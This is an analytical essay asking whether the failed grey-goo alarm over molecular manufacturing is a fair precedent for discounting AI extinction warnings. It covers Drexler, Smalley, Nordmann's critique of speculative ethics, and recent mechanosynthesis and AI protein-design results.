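# Where the comparison between molecular manufacturing and AI risk breaks down

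## Molecular manufacturing, grey goo and the comparison with AI

Molecular manufacturing, which its advocates also call atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of building large products with machines that place reactive molecules exactly where a designer wants them, to within the width of an atom. Nobody has built such a machine, but the idea was famous around 2000, partly for the prospect of cheap abundance and partly for a way it might end life on Earth. In that scenario, known as grey goo, microscopic machines that copy themselves get loose and turn plants, animals and people into more microscopic machines.

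Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are similar. Some researchers expect AI systems to outdo people at most tasks, and fear that such systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend, which could lead to human extinction. Skeptics sometimes reply that clever people once forecast doom from nanotechnology too, and nothing happened. The strength of that reply depends on what the earlier forecast was and why nothing happened.

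### From designed proteins to assemblers

The proposal goes back to *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), a paper by K. Eric Drexler, then at the Space Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Engineers of the time used large tools to make small parts. Drexler pointed out that this approach handles atoms in bulk, so irregularities become more troublesome as devices shrink. Living cells instead build upwards from molecules. The ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, assembles itself from more than 50 different protein molecules, and Drexler proposed starting with similar molecules.

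The first step was to design new proteins. Chemists in 1981 could not predict how a natural protein's chain of amino acids would fold, but this did not rule out design, because an engineer needs only a few proteins that fold predictably and doesn't have to explain every natural one, as a scientist wants to. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would be about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. The next step was to make machine parts from such proteins. Cells already contained examples, such as the rotary motor that turns the bacterial flagellum and the muscle proteins that pull in a straight line. Finally, protein machines would build a second generation of machines by mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically guiding reactive molecules to chosen positions. These new machines would be made of compact,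 rigidly bonded material and could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

Drexler argued by analogy with things that nature or industry had already done, and offered no proof. He called it foolish to underestimate the work required, but he also challenged doubters to say which of three things they denied: that anyone would ever design proteins, that proteins could form complex machines, or that protein machines could build the next generation. Most of the later trouble starts with his passing remark that fully automated production, including the production of more production equipment, would need almost no labour.

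In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers, Drexler introduced the assembler, a molecular machine that could build almost any structure, including a copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, compares the assembler to an industrial robot that holds reactive molecules and controls when and where they react. In the grey goo scenario, self-copying machines consume the living world to make more of themselves. Drexler imagined artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells crowding out real vegetation, and omnivorous artificial "bacteria" spreading like pollen and reducing the biosphere to dust in days. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* treats that passage as the first warning of its kind.

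Grey goo has overshadowed the book's warning about AI. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", Drexler wrote that both advanced AI systems and replicators could escape human control or give overwhelming power to the first state to have them. The two warnings that people now compare therefore have a common source.

*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral work at MIT, made the engineering case for molecular manufacturing. Where the 1981 paper had used analogies, the book calculated how far heat would shake a stiff molecular tool off its target, how much energy molecular bearings would lose to friction, and how a factory might join small parts into larger ones. The physicist Richard Jones, who has argued with the book's defenders for two decades, reports in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* that they still maintain nobody has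 shown the designs to be impossible. Jones is wary of calling something impossible if physical law does not forbid it, but he sees formidable obstacles and little progress in overcoming them.

Other scientists disputed whether assemblers could work at all. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that a manipulator made of atoms would be too thick to fit in the tiny space where a reaction happens, and that the atoms it carried would stick to it. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers for single atoms. He said that enzymes and ribosomes already bring reactive molecules together in controlled positions, and that stiff tools could do the same. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that water rules out many materials an engineer would want. By then they were arguing about whether anyone could position reactive molecules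 well enough to build almost any structure, rather than only the sorts of things that cells build. A committee of the US National Research Council heard an early version of the development plan set out in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005). In 2006 the committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and recommended experiments.

### How the fear spread and the word changed

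For fourteen years grey goo was mostly a worry for enthusiasts. Then in April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine and proposed that people give up certain lines of research. The science writer Philip Ball dates public awareness of grey goo to that article. In *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* (2003), he told an American college audience that grey goo had been everywhere, metaphorically, since Joy wrote about it. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), which was on the bestseller lists over Christmas, also spread the idea. Its villains are swarms of tiny, flying, evolving robots that, in the University of Toronto Magazine's summary, "infect" people and cause them to melt.

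Britain gave the matter particular attention. According to Ball, the government's science minister admitted that his worries about nanotechnology centred on grey goo. In 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles shared these worries, but he wrote a year later that he had never used the term and thought the idea belonged in science fiction. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a major survey of nanotechnology's benefits and problems. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, written in 2004 as that survey appeared, Jones divided the public's fears into a fear that very fine particles might be poisonous and a vaguer unease about taking living things apart and rebuilding them. Jones placed grey goo in the second group.

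The demands for a moratorium were largely about nanoparticles. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation based in Canada, wanted to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials, whose toxicity nobody had properly tested. Bioethicists at the University of Toronto, whom Ball quotes, likewise wrote of calls for a moratorium on "deployment of nanomaterials", which a person could support without believing the claims about assemblers.

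By this time "nanotechnology" had two very different meanings. President Clinton had announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, three months before Joy's article, and Congress put it into law in December 2003. *NNI at 20 years* puts the public investment at about $40 billion by 2023, from more than thirty agencies. Funders used the word for any work at the scale of billionths of a metre, and most of that work concerned materials. The products Jones could list in 2004 were stain-resistant trousers, better sun creams and tennis rackets containing carbon nanotubes.

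Drexler resented the change, writing in his newsletter essay *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies* that the term had been "hijacked" to fund nanomaterials. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) also complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from research paths and strategic competition. By then he and Chris Phoenix, a fellow advocate, were arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines.

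The history of nanotechnology can mislead people who use it as a precedent. Nanotechnology has broadly turned out fine in products such as sun cream, but nobody has been able to find out whether the same is true of assemblers, because none has been built.

### The precedent as an argument

People usually offer the nanotechnology precedent as a remark in passing. Written out, it runs something like this:

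1. Around 2000, molecular manufacturing was an untested technology.
2. Serious people described a way in which it could cause human extinction.
3. Their description alarmed the public and reached ministers.
4. No catastrophe followed.
5. Therefore we should discount the present alarm about AI.

The first four statements are roughly true. The fifth depends on an unstated premise, that AI resembles molecular manufacturing in whatever respect made the first alarm wrong. Many differences between the two don't affect the argument, such as the fact that one threat would consist of diamond-like machinery and the other of software. But the argument fails if they differ in the respect that made the first alarm wrong.

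A town might ignore a flood warning because last year's warning came to nothing. It has some reason to do so if last year's forecasters misread the rainfall and the same people are using the same method now. But if last year's warning was about a planned dam that the builders then abandoned, the lack of a flood that year is no evidence about the risk from a dam that has been built.

The same point fits in a line of arithmetic:

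chance of catastrophe = chance that the technology arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Someone in 1999 might have given molecular manufacturing a 50% chance of arriving by 2010 and, if it arrived, a 20% chance of destroying the biosphere, for an overall risk of 10%. No assemblers existed in 2010, so the 50% estimate now looks too high. The 20% estimate is unchanged, because the technology has not arrived and the estimate has not been tested.

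A catastrophe can fail to happen either because the technology never arrived or because the danger was imaginary, and people at the time gave reasons of both kinds. Ball was unworried in 2003 mainly for the first kind of reason: he thought Drexler's robots would not work, knew that they were far beyond anyone's abilities, and saw nobody seriously trying to make them. Jones added a reason of the second kind. To eat the biosphere, an artificial organism would have to outcompete natural ones that billions of years of evolution have fitted to life at that scale, and he would be very surprised if engineers could make one that did. If he is right, the danger was imaginary even if assemblers could be built. His argument is respectable but unproven, whereas it is a fact that the technology did not arrive.

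Critics of AI warnings can fairly point out that people who were excited or frightened by molecular manufacturing were poor judges of how soon it would come. That is a reason to discount confident dates for AI systems that do not yet exist, but it has much less bearing on systems already in use. The two technologies have also progressed very differently. Jones recalls in *The slow road to digital matter* that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in a 2005 book, predicted full molecular nanotechnology for around 2025 and superhuman AI for 2029. The vision behind the first prediction remains largely unrealised. Jones accepts that opinions differ about where today's AI is heading but thinks nobody can doubt its huge progress.

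The comparison also depends on why molecular manufacturing has not arrived. Jones discusses three kinds of explanation. Some advocates offer a political one, that a conservative scientific establishment denied the idea funding. If that were the full explanation, the precedent would have little bearing on AI, which has no shortage of money. Jones doubts it because American disputes did not constrain anyone in Europe or East Asia, and he asks why China has not gone ahead. The second explanation is practical. Drexler and his followers worked largely in theory and underestimated how hard it is to make anything, a lesson that does extend to other technologies that exist only on paper. The third, which Jones discusses at greatest length, is conceptual. The inside of a cell is wet, sticky and constantly jostled, and designs borrowed from gears and bearings work against those conditions. That would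 be a damning objection to rigid nanomachines, but it has no obvious counterpart in software.

Some people try to strengthen the grey goo precedent by listing other predicted catastrophes that never happened. Such lists are biased, because nobody would survive to record an extinction forecast that came true. The grey goo case avoids this bias because we can observe that nobody built the machines, as well as that the world survived.

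### Who draws the comparison

Of the writers who compare nanotechnology with AI, Ball comes closest to the argument above. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, Ball finds Joy's fears remarkably similar to those that some Silicon Valley leaders now voice about AI, and the essay's subtitle is a warning not to "get tricked again". That warning applies to promises as well as fears. Ball quotes Kurzweil's assurance that factories of the 2020s would turn cheap raw materials and information into almost any product.

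In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel used the nanotechnology precedent to question the judgement of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to develop the case that AI could kill everyone. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky had expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with extinction as the default result. Garfinkel understands that this forecast was a substantial part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the organisations behind the later alarm about AI. The institute's original aim was to build a safe superintelligence quickly, because nothing else was expected to contain the nanotechnology.

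One reader objected that the forecast deserved no more weight than a bad school essay. In reflections added to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age start an organisation on the strength of their essays. Another critic thought that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record. Garfinkel had called his own examples cherry-picked, but he still found the two predictions "strikingly analogous". Even if he is right, the analogy is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, and it doesn't affect the case of anyone who reached a similar worry by another route.

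A larger group draws the comparison to give advice on governance. Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, scholars of innovation, wrote in The Conversation in October 2023 that nanotechnology had been the AI of its time, and they included grey goo in the comparison. They call the details of the two technologies "a world apart" but see a similar problem in developing either one responsibly. Maynard had worked on nanotechnology's risks for the US government in the early 2000s. He and Dudley say the field did well because it involved campaigners, social scientists and other outsiders early, and that this led to shared standards, partnerships and a 2003 law that wrote broad participation into federal policy. They thought AI was going the other way, with the White House consulting chief executives and Senate hearings favouring technical experts. They recommend involving the public early and often. This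 advice does not depend on AI risk being small, and they describe the challenges of AI as urgent. However, the success they report was with nanomaterials, and nobody has tried those methods on an assembler.

Others have drawn narrower lessons. The World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who thought his side had "probably lost ten years" by worrying about the "ology" instead of working out which dangers were real. Klaessig compares the paths of nanotechnology and biotechnology with a likely path for AI, using driverless cars as the example, to see what responsible development would need. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* is about how people talk up a technology, and expressly declines to predict that AI will fail.

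Jones also makes a complaint that doesn't depend on anyone having got a date wrong. He thinks the online communities that explored the dark side of superintelligence let extreme futures draw attention away from the problems that new technologies are already causing. He takes the point from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who first made it about nanotechnology.

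## The critique of speculative nanoethics and the tests it sets

The complaint that extreme futures distract from present problems is one of three arguments in Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007). Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, was attacking what he called speculative ethics, ethical debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were on its way.

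His main target was human enhancement, and he criticised both its enthusiasts and its opponents. He accepted ethical debate about glasses, Viagra or cosmetic surgery, which already exist and have a particular effect on an otherwise unaltered body. He objected to debate about immortality, new senses and the merging of minds with machines, which would remove human limits altogether and need breakthroughs that he thought "theoretically possible at best".

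Molecular manufacturing and AI both appear in the article's list of examples. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, held that if molecular manufacturing might arrive within 20 to 50 years, society should prepare for global abundance and reorganise its economies. The futurologist Ian Pearson and others held that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, legislators should change the criminal law to hold machines responsible. Both examples are about adjusting to a technology that works, and neither is a warning of disaster. Applying Nordmann's critique to warnings of extinction therefore extends it to a kind of claim he did not discuss.

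### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann called the basic mistake foreshortening the conditional. A writer begins with "if this technology were possible" and ends as though it had been shown to be possible. His clearest example is about life extension. A writer can legitimately say that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment would amount to murder. But the argument then becomes that anyone who doubts whether research can achieve immortality in any relevant period is complicit in murder. This turns a question about an imaginary situation into an accusation against present-day sceptics, without offering any evidence about ageing.

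Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, breaks the mistake into steps, using Nordmann's example of molecular manufacturing. Someone first imagines a future in which the technology arrives within 20 to 50 years and causes global abundance. They accept this future as plausible without checking it, and stop considering others. They then conclude that society must start designing a new economic order. They never examine their assumptions that the technology will arrive and that it will have the predicted effect, and a forecast of catastrophe depends on the same two assumptions.

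Conditional reasoning is legitimate in itself, since people could hardly plan without it. In a footnote, Nordmann says that foreshortening also consists in skipping the present conditions that determine whether the "if" can come true. So a person who examines those conditions carefully before saying what would follow has not made the mistake.

Nordmann found it in respectable places. In January 2006 the *Guardian* columnist Madeleine Bunting described a world thirty years away in which people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. She assured readers who might find this far-fetched that it was the most conservative of a range of scenarios. The forecast seemed sober only because other people had made wilder ones. Nordmann pointed out that her assurance did not come from consulting cognitive scientists or medical researchers.

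### Making a remote future look close

Much of *If and Then* is about how writers lend credibility to the "if". One way is to confuse what is physically possible, meaning anything that does not contradict the laws of nature, with what is technically possible, meaning only what humans can build. Nordmann thought that many promises about nanotechnology rested on the unexamined assumption that whatever is physically possible is also technically possible.

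He borrowed an illustration from Alasdair Urquhart, who had written about thought experiments in the philosophy of mind. A program that can pass for a human in conversation exists as a mathematical object, because some Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) could run it. Whether anyone could build a device to run it depends on how much time and memory the computation needs. Similarly, if Drexler's defenders are right that nobody has shown his designs to be impossible, they have established only that the machines are physically possible, not that anyone could build them.

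Growth curves can also make a remote future look close. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip, and roughly a computer's power, doubles about every two years. Kurzweil and others drew similar curves for technology in general. Nordmann objected that this extrapolates twice, from the past to the future and from one industry to all the others. He added that Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling, because the computer industry used it as a roadmap. Most other fields have no such roadmap. Once readers accept the curve as a law of history, the phrase "if present trends continue" becomes what he called "a virtual assurance". His example was a forecast about brain–computer interfaces, and he doubted that the measured trend even led towards the promised ability.

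Other writers made future technologies seem close by likening them to past ones. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that agriculture, plumbing and clothes were all attempts to transcend human nature, so enhancement would be nothing new. Nordmann replied that plumbing makes the world easier to live in but leaves people as limited as before. He thought this was true of all known technology, and that we can learn little from its long record about whether anyone can remove those limits.

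Nordmann's most important criticism for AI is that speculative ethics reverses the burden of proof. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that much opposition to cognitive enhancement might come from an irrational preference for the way things are. They argued that someone who objects equally to raising and lowering human intelligence seems to believe that the present level is exactly right, and should give a reason for that belief. Nordmann thought this put the burden on the wrong side. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence of a threat, but Bostrom and Ord expected people who declined to prepare for an unknowable future to prove that they weren't biased. He compared this with creationists, who say that if evolutionary biologists cannot offer absolute proof, they should accept creationism as one more unproven theory.

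Nordmann then made the same charge about AI. In another 2006 essay, Bostrom had written that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was "at least as unwarranted" as assuming the opposite. He concluded that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption, and that it was important to consider that people might build intelligent machines within 50 years. According to Nordmann, this amounts to saying that we must take a possibility seriously whenever we cannot be sure it is impossible. He called it an inference from lack of certainty to equal probability.

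That seems too harsh. Saying that nobody should assume either outcome doesn't imply that the two are equally likely. Bostrom had also published an almost identical passage several years earlier, in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), and there he went on to give reasons. The paper cited estimates that matching the human brain would take between 100 million and 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at about 10 million MIPS, and IBM planned to have one running at over 1 billion by about 2005. The highest estimate for the brain was 100 times that, or between six and seven doublings away. At two years per doubling, Bostrom expected computers to reach it before 2019.

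He was less definite about software. Engineers might learn enough from neuroscience to copy how the brain learns, though computational neuroscience was only about fifteen years old. Or they might take a frozen brain apart, record every connection and simulate the brain on a computer.

In its earlier context, at least, the passage did more than appeal to ignorance, but some of Nordmann's other objections still apply. The hardware argument extends a growth curve, although it does so for computers, to which Moore's law properly applies, and Bostrom warned that the trend could stop at any time. The software argument relies heavily on what is possible in principle. Molecular nanotechnology would have produced the machines that were to take the frozen brain apart, so one of Bostrom's two routes to AI assumed that molecular manufacturing would come first.

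### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

Nordmann's second argument would apply even if everyone reasoned perfectly. People have limited time and attention for ethical questions, and what they spend on a remote future is not available for the present. While ethicists discussed machines that could read thoughts, surgeons were already putting electrodes into patients' brains. This treatment, deep-brain stimulation, relieves tremors and severe depression, but it can also change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch, and Nordmann thought it deserved far more scrutiny. He also complained that molecular manufacturing overshadowed the development of new materials, and pointed out that few technical developments of the twentieth century had mattered more than materials such as plastics.

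The shortage of attention depended partly on how much ethical work people were producing, and what kind. *Mind the gap* (Mnyusiwalla, Daar and Singer, 2003) reported plenty of money for nanotechnology but very little serious research on its ethical, legal and social implications. "As the science leaps ahead, the ethics lags behind," wrote the three Toronto bioethicists, who feared that the lag could derail the whole field.

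By 2009, when Nordmann and the science-policy scholar Arie Rip published the commentary *Mind the gap revisited*, the response included a dedicated nanoethics journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought a new gap had replaced the old one, because most of this work was too futuristic and neglected less dramatic developments that mattered more. One of their examples was remote monitoring, which was likely to transform relations between patients, doctors and hospitals but had attracted little attention from nanoethicists.

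They called the result an "over-supply of speculative ethics" and attributed it partly to philosophers, who had always worked with hypothetical cases and now had a market for their services. Promoters also benefited, because ethical debate lent credibility to a technology's supposed power, and so the most visionary promoters were the first to call for it. This account of the incentives is plausible, but Nordmann and Rip did not count how many of the 100 papers were speculative, so the oversupply remains their own judgement of the field.

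Nordmann and Rip saw two dangers in the oversupply. It can draw attention away from present developments, which then go unquestioned, and fears about the most futuristic visions can make people wary of ordinary research. They wanted ethicists to examine the quality of promises before discussing their consequences. They also wanted each technology considered separately, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller semiconductors raise different questions.

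The main reply is that a severe outcome can merit preparation even when it is unlikely. In a 2007 collection on nanoethics, which Nordmann and Rip quote, the editors argued that advanced nanotechnology might be a remote possibility but would be disruptive enough to deserve consideration. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports this, since a 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives is worse on average than a 50% chance of losing ten. Nordmann and Rip answered that the argument overlooks opportunity costs, because other questions may be more important. Finding out whether they are requires estimating how likely and how bad each outcome is, including the speculative ones. Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, took a middle position. He accepted speculation about future technologies if people first clarify what they know and what they are assuming, but he preferred to call the result "explorative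 philosophy" rather than applied ethics.

Waiting for problems to appear can also make them harder to address. Nordmann regarded patience as one sensible strategy for ethicists, and cited the toxicity of nanoparticles as a real problem for which it had worked. But patience runs into the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. As Urueña explains it, a technology is easiest to influence early, when people know least about its effects. Patience worked tolerably well for nanoparticles because regulators could respond after the first products were on sale. It would be a poor strategy for a danger that left nobody able to respond.

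### Questions about a transformed humanity

Nordmann's third and most philosophical argument is that we cannot, strictly speaking, imagine ourselves as something other than we are, so some questions about a transformed humanity have no intelligible meaning. He considered a proposal to improve the human species by making more people like Mahatma Gandhi or Martin Luther King. He saw no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better off, and wondered whether a crowd of Gandhis and Kings would start beating one another up.

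In his view, enthusiasts get around this by treating a person as a technical system with separate features and putting each feature into the comparative, so that smart becomes smarter and strong becomes stronger. Each step sounds like an improvement, but nobody has said what it would mean to improve a whole person living among other people. Nordmann also thought that anyone who tries to judge a transformed future has only bad options. They can measure it against a supposedly fixed human nature or against present conditions that will no longer apply, decide for people not yet born what is good for them, or decline to judge at all.

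Readers may well doubt this argument, since people regularly make choices, such as having a first child, without being able to imagine who they will be afterwards. The argument is also about whether a different kind of life would be better. It has little force against concerns about grey goo, because nobody needs to imagine a transformed self to understand what it would mean for machines to consume every living thing.

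### What a warning needs

Nordmann objected to presenting a public debate about molecular manufacturing as foresight, but he saw nothing wrong with the debate itself if it helped a society reflect on itself. Nor did he object to imagining improbable scenarios. Philosophers have long used them, such as Descartes's demon who deceives us about everything we perceive, and take them seriously enough to learn from them without believing them.

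Nordmann's model for real foresight was the response to global warming. He wrote that politicians and the public had first convinced themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without needing to assume any entirely new capability or dramatic breakthrough in basic science. They then looked for political measures and specific technical programmes that might slow or stop it, although he doubted they were doing enough. In a footnote he added that a reasonable extrapolation can come from a physical model of the consequences of conditions that humans have already created. Urueña notes that people can make the opposite mistake with climate change by treating a well-supported future as an abstraction.

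Nordmann's second way to recognise reasonable extrapolations is to look for visions of the future that underwrite currently funded research. Some biomedical research, for instance, might treat human cells as factories whose machinery breaks down and can be repaired. A critic can question that picture now, without deciding whether tiny robots will ever carry out the repairs, because it already affects how scientists work and how people think about themselves.

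He never put these points into a checklist, but together with his objections they yield five tests for a warning about technology:

1. Is there good evidence that the trend behind the warning is real, and a reason to expect it to continue?
2. Could the feared outcome happen without an entirely new capability or a breakthrough in basic science?
3. Is there reason to think that people can build the technology, beyond the fact that no law of nature forbids it?
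4. Do the people giving the warning offer evidence for it, or do they ask doubters to prove that the danger is impossible?
5. Does the imagined technology guide research that somebody is paying for now?

The fifth test is weaker than it looks. Passing it shows that a vision deserves scrutiny, but not that it is plausible, since a funder can pay for a project that will never work. The second test is very demanding. Every technology was once a new capability, so a warning issued well before a technology exists will almost always fail, even if it later turns out to be right. A warning that fails a test lacks a certain kind of support but may still be true.

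Richard Jones gave a sympathetic account of these ideas in *Against nanoethics*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He had met Nordmann at a working group on human enhancement, where Nordmann surprised him by doubting at the outset that the subject was worth studying. Jones stressed that such study can make a technology seem inevitable when people could steer it or choose a different one. He also observed that some of the people most prone to arguing from "if" to "then" have a strong intellectual or emotional stake in the outcome.

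Jones's post lists what Nordmann wanted institutions to do. A committee of historians and statisticians would assess Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth. Scientists and engineers would say publicly which physically possible things are also technically feasible. An academy would report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility, as Jürgen Altmann had already urged. The US National Research Council's committee considered much the same question in 2006 but did not settle it.

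## Whether existing technology leads to the feared one

AI exists and assemblers do not, but that alone does not rule out the comparison with nanotechnology, which also existed in 2004, in products such as sun cream and tennis rackets. These products brought assemblers no closer, because nanomaterials were not on a development path to molecular manufacturing, despite the shared name. Improving sun cream means making better particles, and no series of such improvements leads to a machine that places reactive molecules.

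A sceptic can likewise argue that a chatbot may be no closer to a superintelligent machine than sun cream is to an assembler, with only the word "AI" connecting them. The important question is whether more of the same work on the existing technology would eventually produce the feared one.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the risks of molecular manufacturing around 2015 and distinguished it from existing nanotechnology. It noted that carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning microscopes all count as nanotechnology, but that none of them allows anyone to program the manufacture of a large object. The US government's 2015 budget provided more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology but included no focused effort on molecular manufacturing. Still, scanning microscopes and folded DNA are more plausible starting points for molecular manufacturing than nanotubes are. Researchers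 describe a "hard" pathway, which uses microscope probes to put atoms in place, and a "soft" one, which starts from biological molecules that assemble themselves.

### Moving atoms with a probe

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip just above a surface and measures the tiny electric current that crosses the gap. The tip can also move atoms, and in 1990 researchers at IBM used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms on cold nickel to spell the company's name. The xenon atoms only rested on the metal, so moving them did not make chemical bonds. In 2003 a Japanese team used a related microscope to pick single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put them back by mechanical force, at 78 K (about −195 °C). Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, ranks this among the field's most important experiments because it showed that mechanosynthesis was possible, but an experimental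 "dark age" followed.

Most of the effort in those years went into theory. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had taken up Drexler's ideas, led a collaboration that hoped to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. They wanted to build in diamond because it is stiff, and they calculated which molecular tools might place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The only experimental team to join them was that of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had earlier criticised their proposals in detail.

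Moriarty's team started in 2008, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of the surface. When a probe loses its shape on silicon, an experimenter can often restore it by pushing the probe gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the probe to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The team had more success after moving to silicon, where its results included a mechanical switch that a probe could flip. In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

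The newest experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. Freitas and Merkle are among the many co-authors of its papers. Experimenters rarely know how the atoms at the end of a probe are arranged, and the company began with this decades-old problem. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) got round it in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* by reversing the usual setup. Their probe ends in a flat terrace of silicon, and the sharp points are molecules standing on the sample below, each with three legs, a rigid cage and a pair of carbon atoms on top. As the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule produces an image of the probe, so the experimenters can see the surface they are about to change.

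An iodine atom caps each molecule to keep it from reacting too early. To carry out a reaction, the experimenters remove the cap with a voltage, line the molecule up with a chosen atom and set the voltage to zero. They then bring the two sides together, going 50 picometres (less than half the length of the carbon pair) deeper on each try. In the first demonstration, the molecule pulled a single hydrogen atom off the probe.

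In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on from removing atoms to adding them. They used voltage pulses to strip two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, leaving a reactive site, then pressed the molecule against it. When they pulled back, the carbon pair stayed on the silicon. They repeated this with fresh molecules to draw an X from 18 carbon atoms. They also attached new pairs to ones already in place, making four-carbon structures that nobody had reported before. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon and designed another that removes silicon atoms.

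| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the neighbouring pair too | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
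| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool, at 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| The same at 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

These results bear on Smalley's objection that atoms would stick to whatever carried them. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon pair behind only about half the time, and in many other tries it pulled a silicon atom away instead. Calculations put the bond between tool and carbon at 5.21 electronvolts and the bond between carbon and silicon at 5.18, so neither was clearly weaker. Blue and colleagues then shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium atom at the top of its cage with carbon, which raised the bond between tool and carbon to 5.49 electronvolts. The new tool never left its carbon behind and took a silicon atom every time. Chemists can therefore control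 what sticks to what, at least for these few reactions. Whether such control would extend to almost any structure, which Smalley doubted, remains an open question.

Existing technology is still very far from a molecular factory. An eight-carbon pattern needs four transfers, and if they fail independently, all four succeed about 70% of the time (0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84). Rintamaki notes that the assembler arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms. If each step placed one atom and nobody corrected mistakes, a failure rate of one in a million per step would leave a 2% chance of a flawless arm. Some faults might do no harm, and Blue and colleagues have removed a stray silicon atom as a first form of error correction, but nobody has shown how to correct errors on the scale of an arm.

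Speed is an even bigger problem. *Nanosystems* proposed to assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, using devices that each perform more than a million operations a second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. At a million operations a second and one atom per operation, each device would place 10¹⁰ atoms in 10,000 seconds, so the job would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Cowie and colleagues use one microscope and take a new image after every 50-picometre step.

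Rintamaki divides the route to molecular manufacturing into five stages: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. The Ottawa experiments have completed the first stage and started the second, but nobody has used mechanosynthesis to make a motor. Unlike work on sun cream, more experiments of this kind would at least address the problem of how to achieve molecular manufacturing.

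### From a protein that binds to a factory

Drexler proposed the soft pathway in 1981 and still prefers it. It has produced more varied structures than the hard one. Researchers can design strands of DNA that fold themselves into spheres, cubes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. Another team built a chemical arm that picks up a molecule, swings it across and releases it, though changes in the acidity of the liquid drive the arm. None of these devices makes other products to order.

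In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that protein design held this route up for 40 years and that AI has now removed the obstacle. He points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, and to newer models that design proteins. He admits that the chain of developments needed "remains long".

Recent results support the design part of his argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models that designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Anthropic's Claude has also designed binding proteins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (August 2026) reported success against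 14 of 15 targets, with 22–35% of designs binding, compared with 10–15% typically in the field. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins.

Even a 10% success rate would not be a serious obstacle here, because a laboratory can make a hundred designs, test them all and keep the ten that work. Drexler's 1981 argument required only a few proteins that fold predictably, and researchers now have far more than that.

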